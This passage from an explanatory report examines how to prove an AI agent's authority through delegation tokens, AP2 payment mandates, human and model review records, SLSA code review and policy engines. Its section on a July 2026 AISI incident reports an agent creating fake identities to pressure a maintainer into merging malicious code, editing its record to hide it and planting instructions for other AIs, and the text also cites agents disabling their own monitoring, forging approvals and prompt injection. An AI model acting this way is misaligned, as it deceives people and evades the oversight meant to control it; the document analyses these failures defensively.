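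| 2 | Orchestrator | Research analyst agent | Search, browse | $0.50 |
| 3 | Research analyst agent | Temporary agent | Search | $0.10 |

When the temporary agent calls the search tool, the tool's server checks the chain from the beginning:

1. For the first link, it looks up the public key of whoever started the task and verifies the signature. This link sets the outer limits, including a maximum of three handovers.
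2. For the second, it verifies the orchestrator's signature and confirms that search and browse fall within "all tools" and that $0.50 is no more than $5.00. It also checks the expiry time and that the orchestrator gave a reason for the handover.
3. For the third, it repeats these checks against the second link. Search is one of the analyst's two tools, and $0.10 is within $0.50.
4. Finally, it compares the call with the limits that remain. A search passes, but a call to the browsing tool fails because the third link dropped that tool.

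An outsider can repeat the signature checks later with the public keys. Prakash notes that macaroons, the token format that *CAPMAS* uses, lack this advantage. Anyone who can verify a macaroon could also forge one, and Basu's receipts have the same weakness.

The checks leave some room for abuse. Each budget is a ceiling for one token, and the verifier doesn't add up spending across tokens. The analyst, whose own limit was $0.50, could create twenty temporary agents with $0.10 each, for a total of $2.00, and every token would verify. Prakash leaves total spending to the software that runs the agents. In *AGENTCAP*, a gateway checks the remaining budget before each action, which requires a current count that no signed token can contain. The rule about reasons is also easy to satisfy, because the verifier rejects only a missing or empty reason, so an agent could write "research" every time.

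In a test, Prakash's software rejected all 600 attacks, 100 of each of six kinds. An ordinary signed token stopped four of the six kinds but missed handovers beyond the permitted number and handovers with no reason. None of the attacks involved an agent misusing a tool it was allowed to use, which Prakash considers outside the scope of a token. In a trial with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, creating and checking the tokens took only 2.35 ms of a task that lasted about 2.7 seconds. The trial ran on a single machine, so it did not include the delays of a real network.

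The last agent can add a block that reports the result and the cost, but this is only the agent's own claim unless another party also signs it. Prakash makes little provision for revoking tokens and relies on them expiring within an hour. Someone who copies a token may be able to reuse it until it expires.

Revoking part of a chain can be complicated when several people share an agent. The survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes a system, VERA, that removes a single link and keeps a shared agent available as long as another valid chain leads to it. A verifier would then have to establish which chain the agent was relying on when it acted.

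### What each credential binds

These credentials differ most in how they treat arguments:

| Credential | Agent | Task | Arguments | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delegation token (South and colleagues) | Reference to the agent's ID token | Scope limits, and a summary of the goal if the user adds one | Only if the scope limits include them | Expiry or revocation |
| OAuth access token (Kasselman and colleagues) | The agent's identifier | Scopes, without the instruction behind them | Usually none | Expiry |
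| Transaction token (Kasselman and colleagues) | Identity details from the access token | One transaction | Details such as the amount | Short expiry |
| Invocation-bound token (Prakash) | Every agent in the chain | Tools and a written reason | None in the standard checks | Expiry, usually within an hour |

Despite their name, invocation-bound tokens don't normally fix the details of a particular call. Prakash's standard checks cover the tool, budget, number of handovers and time. An operator can write more elaborate rules, but if a token contains only the standard checks, a verifier can't tell from it who was supposed to receive an email.

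### When a valid token doesn't authorize the request

Aashis Luitel describes a failure in Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026). A user tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it. The agent finds one and orders it. It can do so because the user approved its access to the shop weeks earlier, and the resulting OAuth token still permits purchases. The retailer's record of the order, the payment service's record of the charge and the agent company's record of the instruction are all accurate. But the retailer never received the instruction, so its system had no basis for refusing the order.

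The scope in this case was broad because it covered everything the agent might need to do for the user. An operator could exploit this by requesting every scope at the start, when users are keen to get the agent working, and later citing that approval as permission for whatever the agent did.

An agent can also use a valid token on behalf of someone who has no right to the access it gives. Suppose a company's shared assistant can read every folder, and an intern asks it for the salary files. If the assistant uses its own token, the file service receives a genuine request from a program that is allowed to read them. This is known as the confused deputy problem. If the token had named the intern as the user, the file service could have refused the request.

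Naming the user in a token doesn't protect against instructions planted in a document or web page, because the agent still sends the request under the user's name. Surapani and colleagues therefore recommend considering two kinds of record together at each tool call: a delegation record, which establishes what authority the agent has, and a provenance record, which traces the content that led to the call. A token covers only the delegation, so it can't show where the instruction came from.

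Agents can also obtain tokens without involving a user. In OAuth's client credentials grant, the agent identifies itself to the authorization server and receives a token on its own behalf. This is reasonable for routine jobs such as a nightly backup, but the token proves only that the server gave the agent access. *Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026) proposes a version of AIMS for platforms that host many agents for each customer, in which an agent gets its access token by presenting a grant that the platform has signed. An operator could offer either kind of token as proof that somebody approved a task, so a verifier should check whether the token names a person as well as the agent, and whether the server recorded that person's approval.

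### Payment mandates

Designers of payment systems have gone furthest in connecting a grant of authority to a particular action. Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025, and working groups at the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for authentication standards, are now continuing to standardize it. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* defines two signed permissions, called mandates. The Checkout Mandate shows the merchant what the agent may buy, and the Payment Mandate shows the payment companies what the agent may pay.

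If the user is present, the merchant first signs the checkout, which lists the goods and the price. A sample checkout in AP2's *Agent Authorization* is for a $150 rabbit. The agent prepares both mandates and includes the hash of the signed checkout in each. It then passes them to a "trusted surface", a screen that must run ordinary code, not a language model. The user sees the purchase there, and approving it produces the signature. If the rabbit or its price changed, the hash in the mandates would no longer match the checkout.

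If the user will be away, the agent needs permission before anyone knows the exact purchase, for example to buy a pair of shoes when the price drops below $100. The user signs "open" mandates, which contain the conditions, an expiry time and the agent's public key. Another sample mandate lists one model of shoe and one merchant and expires after an hour. When the agent finds a suitable offer, it signs "closed" mandates for that checkout with its own key and presents them with the open ones. The merchant must check the purchase against every condition and reject the purchase if its software doesn't recognise one of them.

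The merchant and its payment processor return signed receipts that state whether they accepted the mandates. In a dispute, a verifier checks both mandates, recomputes the hash of the checkout and confirms that each receipt refers to the right mandate. If everything matches, the records can serve as evidence of "what the user, and each role saw". They could disprove a customer's claim to have ordered a different rabbit, or show that a merchant charged more than the signed price.

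The strength of this evidence depends on who signs the mandate. AP2 allows the user to sign with a digital credential from an outside issuer, such as a payment card credential. It also allows the company that provides the agent to show the user the mandate and then sign it with the company's own key. The company must prevent the agent from using that key by itself, but a merchant has to trust that it has done so. A mandate signed with the company's key is the company's statement that the user agreed, which is weaker evidence if the dispute is between the user and that company.

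AP2 also relies on the agent to obey the rule against presenting an open mandate again unless it receives a rejection. An agent that ignored this rule could show the same permission for one pair of shoes to two merchants. Each merchant would find that its sale met the conditions, so catching the duplicate would require someone with records of both sales. The specification leaves open how long the parties must keep their records and how an investigator obtains them, so a valid mandate may be impossible to find by the time of a dispute.

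### The dispute over unwanted purchases

A merchant that follows AP2 must have a Checkout Mandate before it completes a sale, and an agent with permission only to search shouldn't have one. The headline on Luitel's Fortune article, which calls AP2 "no help when it [the agent] buys something you didn't approve", is therefore too harsh in the case of the shirt. The agent could still buy the shirt from a shop that accepts an ordinary OAuth token and a stored card.

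The criticism is stronger when the user did authorize a purchase. In *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, Wagman (2026) imagines an agent that plans a family holiday within a $5,000 budget. It books nonrefundable flights for the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach, and it accepts an offer from the airline's agent that removes the checked bags. Every payment is within the budget, and every merchant delivers what the agent ordered. Wagman argues that a signature can prove what the user authorized, but not that the agent understood the user's wishes or acted in the user's interest.

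How much AP2 would help this family depends on what the mandate contained. AP2's sample conditions cover goods and merchants, and developers can define others, such as travel dates. If the mandate included the right dates, the flights violated it and the airline should have refused the booking. If the agent had misunderstood and the user had approved a mandate with the wrong dates, the signature would be evidence against the user. If the mandate contained only a budget, every check would succeed and the records would be accurate, even though nobody wanted the holiday that was booked.

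AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* presents the mandates as supporting evidence that payment networks can use to establish their own rules on accountability and liability. It doesn't claim that the protocol decides who is right. One of its principles is "Verifiable Intent, Not Inferred Action", meaning that a payment should rest on proof of what the user wanted and not on a model's interpretation. To reduce misunderstandings, an agent that will buy something in the user's absence must first repeat the task back, and the user must confirm it, for instance with a fingerprint. A merchant that finds the request too vague can require the user to return and confirm the details.

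These steps can catch a mistake that the user notices, but a mandate can't enforce a preference that nobody wrote down. Wagman wants mandates to include priorities and conditions such as "nothing nonrefundable without asking me". OpenAI's ChatGPT Wallet, launched in November 2026, avoids much of the problem by requiring the user to approve every purchase. Wagman doubts this will last, because an agent that needs approval each time offers little more than a faster checkout.

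### Authority that an agent infers

Written permissions rarely cover everything a task involves, so agents have to work out what an instruction allows. ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026) that OpenAI agents had taken routine instructions as permission for steps nobody had approved. An agent's explanation that it thought it had permission may help an investigator understand what went wrong, but it doesn't give a verifier a grant to check. A credential that made the steps technically possible doesn't show that anyone authorized them either.

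Permissions may also be inferred before anyone issues a credential. Kasselman and colleagues expect someone to translate the user's instruction into a list of permissions before the agent requests access, but their draft doesn't cover how. If the agent does this and interprets the instruction too broadly, it will request too much, and the authorization server may then issue a valid token for permissions the user never intended. *CAPMAS* uses a trained model to derive structured permissions from free text. Cryptography can't make a model's choice of scope correct, though it can stop later agents from expanding that scope, as *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* points out.

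South and colleagues consider ordinary language too ambiguous as the only control, since "sensitive data" can mean different things in different contexts. They suggest letting a model draft the permissions and having the user review and correct them before they take effect. For example, a user might write that the agent can use the "projectAlpha" folders but not the financial ones, and the model would turn this into exact rules, including one that blocks a folder named "financials2023". South and colleagues leave the accuracy of such translations to future research. They also recommend basing the rules on resources, such as files and accounts, because ordinary software can enforce those limits even if someone has tricked the model.

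Luitel would have the agent company keep both the user's original instruction and the structured version the user approved. For the shirt, the approved version might limit the search to 15 minutes and forbid the agent to buy anything or pass purchasing power to another agent. In a dispute, a verifier could compare the purchase with the approved limits, and those limits with the original instruction. If the user had approved a version that allowed buying, the merchant would have had a valid permission, but the instruction "do not buy it" would still show that the translation was wrong.

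## Records that a person reviewed the action

A user who approves a set of limits hasn't necessarily looked at anything the agent later does within them. Many policies therefore require a person to review particular actions before the agent takes them. Under the firm's policy P-7, a signed-in person must approve the recipient and the attachment of each email. As proof, an operator usually produces a record with a name, a time and the word "approved". That record doesn't prove all the separate facts that a proper review involves.

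### The parts of a review

| What must be true | Record that can support it | Whom the verifier must still trust |
|---|---|---|
| The reviewer was eligible | The list of reviewers in force that day | Whoever maintains the list |
| The reviewer was independent of the requester | Evidence of who controls each account | Whoever checked identities when the accounts were opened |
| The reviewer saw this exact action | A signed hash of the recipient, the attachment and any other effect-setting arguments | Whoever runs the screen that displayed them |
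| The approval came first | An outside timestamp on the approval, and the gateway's delivery time | The keepers of both clocks |
| Nothing changed afterwards | A hash that the gateway computed from what it delivered | The gateway |

In symbols, an approval by reviewer r of a request from s meets a policy of independent review if

r ∈ E and c(r) ≠ c(s)

H(shown) = H(approved) = H(executed)

t(approval) < t(execution)

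E is the list of eligible reviewers on that day, and c gives the person or organisation that controls an account. Years later, a verifier can still compare the hashes of the approved and executed actions. The first equality is harder to establish because there is usually no record of what the screen displayed.

A policy might not require all of this. P-7 requires only that a signed-in person approve the email, so Alvarez could give the agent a task and then approve the result. That would comply with P-7, but the firm couldn't honestly describe it to a customer as independent review.

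The table doesn't include understanding because none of these records can establish that the reviewer understood the action. The time a reviewer took provides some indirect evidence. If Alvarez approved a 40-page attachment two seconds after it appeared, Alvarez almost certainly didn't read it in those two seconds. But if Alvarez approved it after 20 minutes, Alvarez could have read every page or been away from the screen.

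### Signing what the reviewer saw

An approval button is weak protection if the agent can press it, and an agent that controls the user's browser may be able to. A hardware security key makes it harder for the agent to approve its own actions. This small device stores a private key and is usually configured to sign only when someone touches it, so the agent can request a signature but can't produce one alone.

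The firm gets this benefit only if reviewers use the key for each approval. If Alvarez uses it only to sign in each morning, an agent with access to the browser can approve emails for the rest of the day. The firm can say that its reviewers use hardware keys in either case, so a verifier should check that the key signed the hash of each approved email, which ties the key to that email. A signed login proves only that somebody with the key started a session.

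Even then, the person touching the key may have seen a different request from the one it signed. Most security keys have no screen, so the reviewer has to read the request on a computer. A malicious harness could display an email to the lawyer while having the key sign the hash of an email to the press. Errico cites research in which attackers forged approval prompts or made the prompt describe a different action from the one that would run. The attacker can then use the approval as evidence that the action was permitted.

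The remedy is to make the displayed request and the signed request the same data. For the document agent, this could work as follows:

1. The mail gateway holds the email and sends a copy to an approval program that the harness can't modify.
2. The approval program displays the recipient's full address and the attachment from that copy, and computes their hash.
3. The reviewer touches the key, which signs the hash, the decision and a random number that the gateway issued for this request.
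4. Before delivery, the gateway checks the signature, confirms that it hasn't already used the random number, and compares the hash with the email it is about to send.

The random number prevents the harness from using one approval to send the same email twice. AP2's "trusted surface" is a similar arrangement for purchases.

The reviewer sees only what the approval program displays. If it displays the sender's label for the recipient, such as "Legal", and hides the address, the reviewer may approve an email to a newspaper. A file can also contain text that one program displays and another hides. An auditor can test for these faults by opening the stored email in the version of the approval program that the reviewer used, so the firm has good reason to keep old versions.

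Collecting the approvals can also be difficult. Errico notes that tool providers typically run approval prompts on their own servers, with no common standard and no single place where the organisation deploying the agent can see them all. The email provider might hold one approval and the payment company another, in different formats and for different lengths of time.

### Two-party review of code

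Software developers have worked out these requirements in more detail than most. They were reviewing each other's changes long before agents started writing code, and their tools already identify each version of a program by a hash. SLSA's *Source* sets out rules for keeping evidence of such reviews. SLSA, short for Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts, is a framework for judging how far to trust the way software was produced. SLSA reorganised the levels for source code in version 1.2:

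| Level | Main requirement |
|---|---|
| 1 | Keep the code in a version control system, which stores each version separately |
| 2 | Preserve the history and issue evidence of how each version came about |
| 3 | Enforce the organisation's own technical controls continuously |
| 4 | Have two trusted persons agree to every change on a protected branch |

A branch is a named line of development, such as "main", and a revision is one fixed version of all the files. A trusted person is a human whom the organisation has authorized to propose and approve changes. Two trusted persons must agree to a change before it enters the protected branch. They can be the person who uploads the change and one reviewer, or two reviewers.

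Suppose a coding agent at the firm proposes a change to the mail gateway's program, and two engineers, Chen and Okafor, have to review it.

1. The main branch points to revision a. The agent uploads a new revision, b₁, under its own account.
2. The platform that hosts the code displays the differences between a and b₁. SLSA requires it to give reviewers a clear view of what accepting the change would do. Chen approves.
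3. The agent then fixes a spelling mistake and also adds a webmail site to the list of permitted destinations. This produces revision b₂.
4. Chen's approval was for b₁, so it doesn't cover the new edits. Chen and Okafor both review b₂ and approve it.
5. The platform confirms that b₂ descends from a, moves the main branch to b₂, and records who made the change, when, and the new revision's identifier.
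6. At the same time, the platform issues source provenance, a statement of how the revision was created and which controls applied. It also issues a shorter summary that states the revision's SLSA level.

Chen's first approval would be the most useful one to an attacker, because an agent could get approval for a harmless change and add the harmful part afterwards. If the platform kept that approval, its page would show two approvals for a change that only Okafor had seen in full. SLSA prevents this by requiring approval of the final revision. It also ties each approval to a particular repository and branch, so the agent couldn't move a change approved for an experimental branch into the live program without a new review. Projects can still define automatic merges that don't need review, such as creating a release branch.

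A customer with access to revision b₂ is entitled to its summary and its provenance. SLSA lets each platform choose the format of its provenance, so a program that checks one platform's provenance may not work with another's. The summary has a standard format, but the values listed for the revision's level run from 0 to 3 and omit level 4, presumably by oversight. A customer who needs proof of two-party review should therefore request the provenance as well.

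The organisation can add its own properties to the summary, under names that start with "ORG_SOURCE_", and decide what they mean. A property called ORG_SOURCE_REVIEWED might mean that two engineers read the change, or only that an automated test ran. But SLSA requires the organisation to document its controls, so the customer can look up the definition.

### Approvals that reviewers sign themselves

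In the arrangement above, all the evidence comes from the platform, which authenticates Chen and Okafor, records their clicks and signs the statement. Someone who takes over the platform, or an administrator's account on it, can produce a false statement with a valid signature.

gittuf, an open-source security tool for the version control system Git, reduces this dependence. Reviewers sign approvals with their own keys, and gittuf stores these in the repository along with a signed policy and a signed log of changes to each branch. An approval contains the branch, the revision it starts from and a hash of the complete set of files that the change would produce. If another change reaches the main branch first, the starting revision no longer matches, and the reviewers have to sign again. SLSA mentions gittuf as one way to identify the people working on a project and to protect its branches.

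With a copy of the repository and these records, an outsider can repeat much of the check on the change to the mail gateway:

- Compute the identifier of b₂ from its files and metadata, and confirm that b₂ descends from a.
- Compare a with b₂ to find out exactly what changed, including the added webmail site.
- Verify both reviewers' signatures against the keys in the policy.
- Compare the hash in each approval with the hash of the files that reached the main branch.

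No calculation can establish that Chen and Okafor are two people, that either of them scrolled down to the webmail site, or that the dates in their approvals are right. If Chen keeps an unprotected signing key on the laptop where the coding agent runs, the agent can approve its own change in Chen's name. gittuf would accept the signature because it can only check that Chen's key was used. Anyone who controls enough of the policy's signing keys can also add reviewers to it.

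### Exceptions to the review requirement

An administrator can often suspend a rule, merge a change and restore the rule a minute later. A screenshot of the settings taken the next day would not show the suspension. SLSA addresses this with a requirement called control continuity. If the firm switches off two-party review, any revision added in the meantime breaks the continuity of that control, and the firm can claim it again only from a new starting revision. A verifier should therefore ask for the revision from which the firm has continuously enforced the control. If that revision was added after an incident, the firm can't claim that the control applied during the incident.

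As an exception to continuity, an organisation may remove material from a repository's history for legal or privacy reasons, and it may keep its log of the removal private. SLSA recommends, but doesn't require, that an administrator be unable to do this without a second trusted person. An outsider who finds a gap may be unable to tell whether it resulted from a court order or an attempt to hide a change.

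Organisations can also exempt software from review permanently. SLSA allows this for a "trusted robot", which it defines as automation that acts in explicitly defined contexts and whose identity and code no single party can influence. One example is Dependabot, which proposes updates to the software a project relies on. Registering a coding agent as a trusted robot so that it can merge its own work would fit this definition badly. Even if no single party can change the agent's code, anyone who can place text where the agent will read it may influence what the agent does.

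Without such an exemption, the review an agent's change needs depends on whose account the agent uses. If the agent uploads under its own account, the uploader isn't a trusted person, so two humans have to review the change. If the agent works through Chen's account, as coding assistants on a developer's own computer often do, the platform records Chen as the uploader, and only Okafor's approval is needed. If Chen never read the code, only one person reviewed it, but the record looks the same as if Chen had written every line. If the agent can also use Okafor's account, it can both write and approve the change, and the record will still name two qualified engineers.

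The firm could prevent much of this by giving every agent its own account and barring agents from using anyone else's. The provenance would then show which changes an agent uploaded, but not which ones a person copied from an agent's output and uploaded as their own.

### The agent that invented supporters

In July 2026, an agent created fake people to try to get a malicious change approved. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, had given several models a hacking exercise in which each had to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 122 runs, 43 of them with Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. AISI had deliberately left internet access on and switched off the developers' filters against hacking misuse, so the models ran under different conditions from those the public gets.

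One Mythos 5 agent looked for a way to complete the exercise by attacking a real, unrelated open-source project. The agent researched the project's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, and submitted a change containing malicious code. It created several fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the change. When someone publicly challenged the change, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) still treats the episode as serious.

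AISI identified 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 runs across all the models, and Mythos 5 took 17 of them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs and that they affected real people and organisations. Anthropic judged the behaviour severe, according to Arghire's *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (2026).

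Counting accounts is therefore a poor way to count reviewers. If S is the set of accounts that supported a change and s is the account that requested it, then

number of reviewers = number of different people among c(a) for a in S, leaving out whoever controls s

Three supporting accounts that all belong to the requesting agent don't count as reviewers. Several agents could also share one account. One agent left instructions on GitHub, which hosted the project, for reusing accounts it had created, and later agents found and used them. A verifier therefore couldn't have worked out how many agents took part, even from a complete list of account names.

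Well-run two-party review would have stopped the fake accounts from approving anything. Under SLSA, people whom the organisation doesn't trust may comment on a change but can't approve it. The agent could still use the accounts to influence someone who could approve it. If the maintainer had given in, the record might have correctly shown that an eligible reviewer, independent of the requester, approved this exact revision before the merge, and that nobody altered it afterwards. Only the discussion around the change would have contained signs of the pressure, and the agent had already begun to edit its part of that discussion. A firm that relies on such discussions as evidence should save a timestamped copy at the moment of approval.

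The incident also supports human review. The maintainer refused the change, and a member of the public who suspected the code opened it in an isolated environment designed for that purpose. AISI concedes that the margin was narrow in several cases and depended on people's vigilance, with no technical barrier as a backup.

Later tests suggest that the problem isn't limited to one run. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes putting eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises and measuring how far each went towards attacking an outsider, with creating a fake identity as one of the stages. Mythos 5 reached the last stage, attempting to deliver malicious code, in 60% of runs. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did so in 32%, and the other six models in 8% or less, including two that never did. However, GPT-6 Astra stated in its reasoning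 in 89% of its runs that the results it was getting were fabricated, so it might behave differently on a real network. Several newer Anthropic models attacked less but also suspected more often that their alignment was being tested, which may partly explain the improvement.

An approval shows that a separate person gave it only if the organisation verifies people before giving them accounts. An employer can do this by issuing a hardware key in person. This is much harder for an open-source project whose contributors have never met. An account's age or history of small contributions is weak evidence, since an agent can build up both. The verifier should check how each approver got an account, as well as whether the account was on the list.

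### Approving each action or a batch

Requiring a person to approve every action gives a verifier one approval to match with each action, but agents work much faster than reviewers. Errico puts their speed at hundreds of tool calls per minute. At 200 a minute, a reviewer would have 0.3 seconds per call to keep up. Errico cites studies in which constant requests overloaded reviewers, who then approved out of habit or stopped supervising, although the specification gives no rates.

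A reviewer who is trying hard may also miss problems, as people often did when they read altered logs for Dai and colleagues. Reading a log differs from approving an email, but those readers knew they were looking for a problem. Someone facing the fiftieth approval request of the day probably expects it to be fine.

If an operator's records include refusals and the time spent on each request, they can show that a reviewer approves requests out of habit. Suppose a reviewer approved 4,990 of 5,000 requests and spent a median of two seconds on each. The approval rate alone would be ambiguous, because the agent may make good requests. But the two-second median would be hard to explain if the policy required the reviewer to read an attachment to each request. The operator could raise the median by disabling the approval button for the first 30 seconds, but reviewers might spend the extra time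 on something else.

A firm can get better evidence by planting requests that the reviewer ought to refuse. If it slipped 20 emails with a wrong recipient into a month's requests and the reviewer refused 19, a customer would have some reason to trust the reviewer's other decisions, but little if the reviewer refused only five. This tests the reviewer's general attention and can't establish that they read a particular email. The firm could also make the planted mistakes obvious or warn its staff, so the customer should choose the examples.

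The alternative is to approve a bounded batch. Suppose the document agent has 500 emails to send, and a careful review of each takes two minutes. Approving them one by one would take almost 17 hours. If the emails were in 25 groups of 20, with one recipient per group, the reviewer could spend ten minutes on each group and finish in just over four hours. Checking each recipient only once saves some of that time without weakening the review. The rest of the saving comes from spending less time on each attachment, at most 30 seconds, which may not be enough.

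Batches also let the reviewer judge actions together. A reviewer shown only an email might not know which confidential file the agent had just opened. Someone who approves the whole task can consider both steps if the request shows them.

How much a batch approval proves depends on how it describes the batch. If it lists the hash of every attachment along with the recipient, a verifier can check each email as precisely as with individual approvals:

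H(recipient, attachment) ∈ approved list, t(execution) < expiry

A description such as "the tax documents for this client" isn't precise enough for that check, because someone later has to decide whether a given file was a tax document, and the operator has an interest in a generous answer. The batch should also have a maximum number of uses, or the agent could send the same approved document a hundred times.

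Nobody can list every action in advance when the agent works out what to do as it goes. For such work, individual approval makes most sense for actions that are rare and hard to undo, such as the first email to a new outside address. A reviewer who handles ten of these a day, instead of hundreds of routine actions, is more likely to consider each one before deciding. This gives the agent a reason to make unusual actions look routine, so a component outside the agent should decide which actions need approval.

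### When the reviewer is another model

Some operators use a second AI model to review an agent's actions, because it can keep up with the agent. The record of such a review can be more complete than that of a human review, because it can include the model's version, its instructions, the exact data it received and its answer. An auditor with access to the same model can repeat the review, but the answer may differ between runs, and the supplier may have withdrawn the model.

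A record of a model's approval establishes that a program returned "approve" when given certain data. It doesn't satisfy a policy that requires a person, and it can't count towards two-party review under SLSA, which defines a trusted person as a human. An operator could obscure the fact that the reviewer was a model by giving it an account with an employee-like name. Even where the policy accepts a model's approval, the verifier needs evidence that someone with the authority to assign that role gave it to the model, and evidence of which actions the role covers.

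Järviniemi and colleagues' results bear on whether a separate model would help. They recreated the July attack in a simulation and stopped Mythos 5 just before it submitted the malicious change. They edited the summary of earlier work that the model relied on, adding up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked directly, that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. But when it resumed the task instead, it continued the attack in every sample, even with all 16 edits. Adding a section that told it not to attack stopped it in 22 of 25 samples.

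Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, they said this would harm real people. A model that only has to judge an action may therefore judge it better than the same model would in the middle of a difficult task. But the gap between answers and actions depended on the question. When the researchers just asked whether the maintainer was real, the gap remained clear in only three models. An operator who writes the reviewer's instructions can influence the verdict by choosing the question, so the record should include the exact wording.

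Different models can also make the same mistakes. All the models tested sometimes gave invalid reasons for believing that the maintainer was simulated. They often took the project's CLAUDE.md file, which holds instructions for an AI coding assistant, as a sign that the maintainer was an AI agent, though human developers who use such assistants have the same file. Every invalid reason the researchers identified favoured the conclusion that would let the attack continue. If the agent and its reviewer are both prone to this error, a second approval adds little, even when the two run under separate accounts and come from different companies.

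Showing the reviewer the agent's reasoning may make the review less reliable. In a separate incident at Anthropic, the company's monitor would probably not have flagged what Mythos 5 did, because the model's faulty reasoning would have made its actions look justified. A reviewer that receives only the proposed action and independently gathered facts is harder to mislead this way, but it may lack the context to recognise a legitimate request.

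The agent can also attack its reviewer. In the July incident, an agent planted hidden instructions where it expected other AI systems to read and follow them, and it tried to get developers' coding tools to run malicious code. An AI reviewer reads whatever the agent submits, so a proposed change could contain a sentence telling the reviewer to approve it. A record with only the verdict and a hash would still pass verification if the reviewer had followed that instruction, so the operator should store the complete input with each verdict for an auditor to search later.

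## Policy written as code and checked by machine

Many rules leave no room for judgment, such as a requirement that a refund be below $500 or that a recipient be on an approved list. Policy-as-code means writing such rules in a formal language so that a program, called a policy engine, can apply them. The engine takes a request, the relevant facts and one version of the policy, and returns "allow", "deny" or, in some systems, "escalate", which sends the request to a person. It gives the same answer every time for the same inputs, whereas two people, or one model on two occasions, can reach different verdicts on the same request. An auditor who has those inputs can therefore repeat the engine's decision years later, which nobody can do with a human approval.

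### A refund rule and three requests

Cedar is an open-source policy language from AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* includes a rule for an agent that processes refunds. In shortened form, it looks like this:

```
permit (
  principal == User::"John",
  action == Action::"refund",
  resource
) when { context.input.amount < 500 };
```

The principal is the user whose token accompanies the request, and the amount comes from the agent's tool call. Cedar also has rules that begin with "forbid". It decides a request r as follows:

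allow(r) ⇔ at least one permit rule matches r, and no forbid rule matches r

Here are three requests under this rule:

| Request | Does the rule match? | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| John, refund of $120 | Yes | Allow |
| Maria, refund of $120 | No, because the user isn't John | Deny |
| John, refund of $500 | No, because 500 is not less than 500 | Deny |

The rule doesn't mention Maria, but Cedar denies every request that no permit rule matches. The third decision is a mistake, because AWS gives the requirement as "$500 or less" but the code permits only amounts below $500. The engine applied the rule correctly, so its log would show nothing wrong.

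Cedar returns only "allow" or "deny", but AI SDK's *Policy-Based Tool Approvals* describes a system with a third result. AI SDK, a toolkit for building AI applications, can consult Open Policy Agent (OPA), an open-source engine whose rules are written in a language called Rego. A Rego rule can return "requires-approval", which pauses the agent until a person decides. A shop could use this to send refunds above $500 to a supervisor. The engine's decision would then prove only that the rule required a review, and evidence that the review took place would have to come from a record of the approval.

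### Policy engines in use for agents

AWS made Cedar-based control of agents generally available in March 2026 (AWS, *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*, 2026). A gateway checks each of the agent's tool calls against the policy before passing it on, and the service logs every decision (AWS, *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*). Administrators can describe a rule in plain English, and a language model translates it into Cedar.

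Cedar evaluates one request at a time. This makes its decisions easy to audit, but it also means Cedar can't express a sequence, such as getting approval before acting (InfoQ, 2026). AWS has since added Dogwood, a language that extends Cedar with conditions on earlier events.

Operators have to add such checks themselves, because the Model Context Protocol has no built-in point for them. Microsoft has released an open-source toolkit for this. The big cloud providers' older permission systems can limit which kinds of tools an agent uses, but Surapani and colleagues found that these systems don't account for which user's task justifies a call.

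An engine that checks every call could slow the agent down or stop legitimate work. Nian and colleagues tested this with Aegis, a firewall built by members of their own team that works with 14 agent frameworks. Aegis extracts all the text from a tool call's arguments, searches it for signs of risk and applies the operator's rules. It then allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a person, and signs a record of the decision. Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in a curated set and wrongly stopped six of 500 harmless calls (1.2%). The median delay was 8.3 ms, and 99% of calls were delayed by no more than 23.1 ms, far less than the seconds a model usually needs to respond.

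The delay figures are useful, but the perfect score against attacks shows very little. Even if the 48 attacks had been a random sample of those an agent will face, Aegis could have a true miss rate of about 6% and still catch all 48 one time in twenty:

1 − 0.05^(1/48) ≈ 0.06

A curated set isn't a random sample, and a real attacker can study the rules and look for a gap. The 500 harmless calls were database queries, file reads, web requests and text processing, so the false alarm rate for payments or emails could be quite different. If it stayed at 1.2%, an agent making 200 calls a minute would have two or three stopped by mistake every minute. A more basic limit for proving authority is that Aegis records which agent made the call and in which session, but not the full chain of delegation behind it.

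### Replaying a past decision

Suppose someone disputes a refund of $480 that an agent issued for John in May. The verifier can run the decision again:

D = E(P, r, x)

D is the decision, E the engine, P the policy, r the request and x any other facts the policy used. Each has to be the version that applied in May. Open Policy Agent's *Decision Logs* lists fields that cover most of this:

| Needed for the replay | Field in OPA's log | What can go wrong without it |
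|---|---|---|
| Exact request | The input given to the policy | The verifier tests a different user or amount |
| Policy version | A revision identifier for each package of rules | A later version gives a different answer |
| Engine version | A label such as "v1.19.0" | A later engine treats the rule differently |
| Outside facts | The results of lookups whose answers can change | A fresh lookup returns today's facts |
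| Original decision | The result, with an identifier and a time | There is nothing to compare with the replay |

The revision identifier only names a version of the rules, so the operator also has to keep the rules themselves. Each log entry should include a hash of the rules, like the policy digest in Farley's receipts.

Replaying a decision requires the time at which it was made, which is easy to overlook. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* includes a rule that forbids refunds more than 90 days after the order. If an order was placed on 1 March, the engine allows a refund on 20 May, 80 days later. A verifier who replays that decision in December with the current date gets "deny", even though nobody has tampered with anything.

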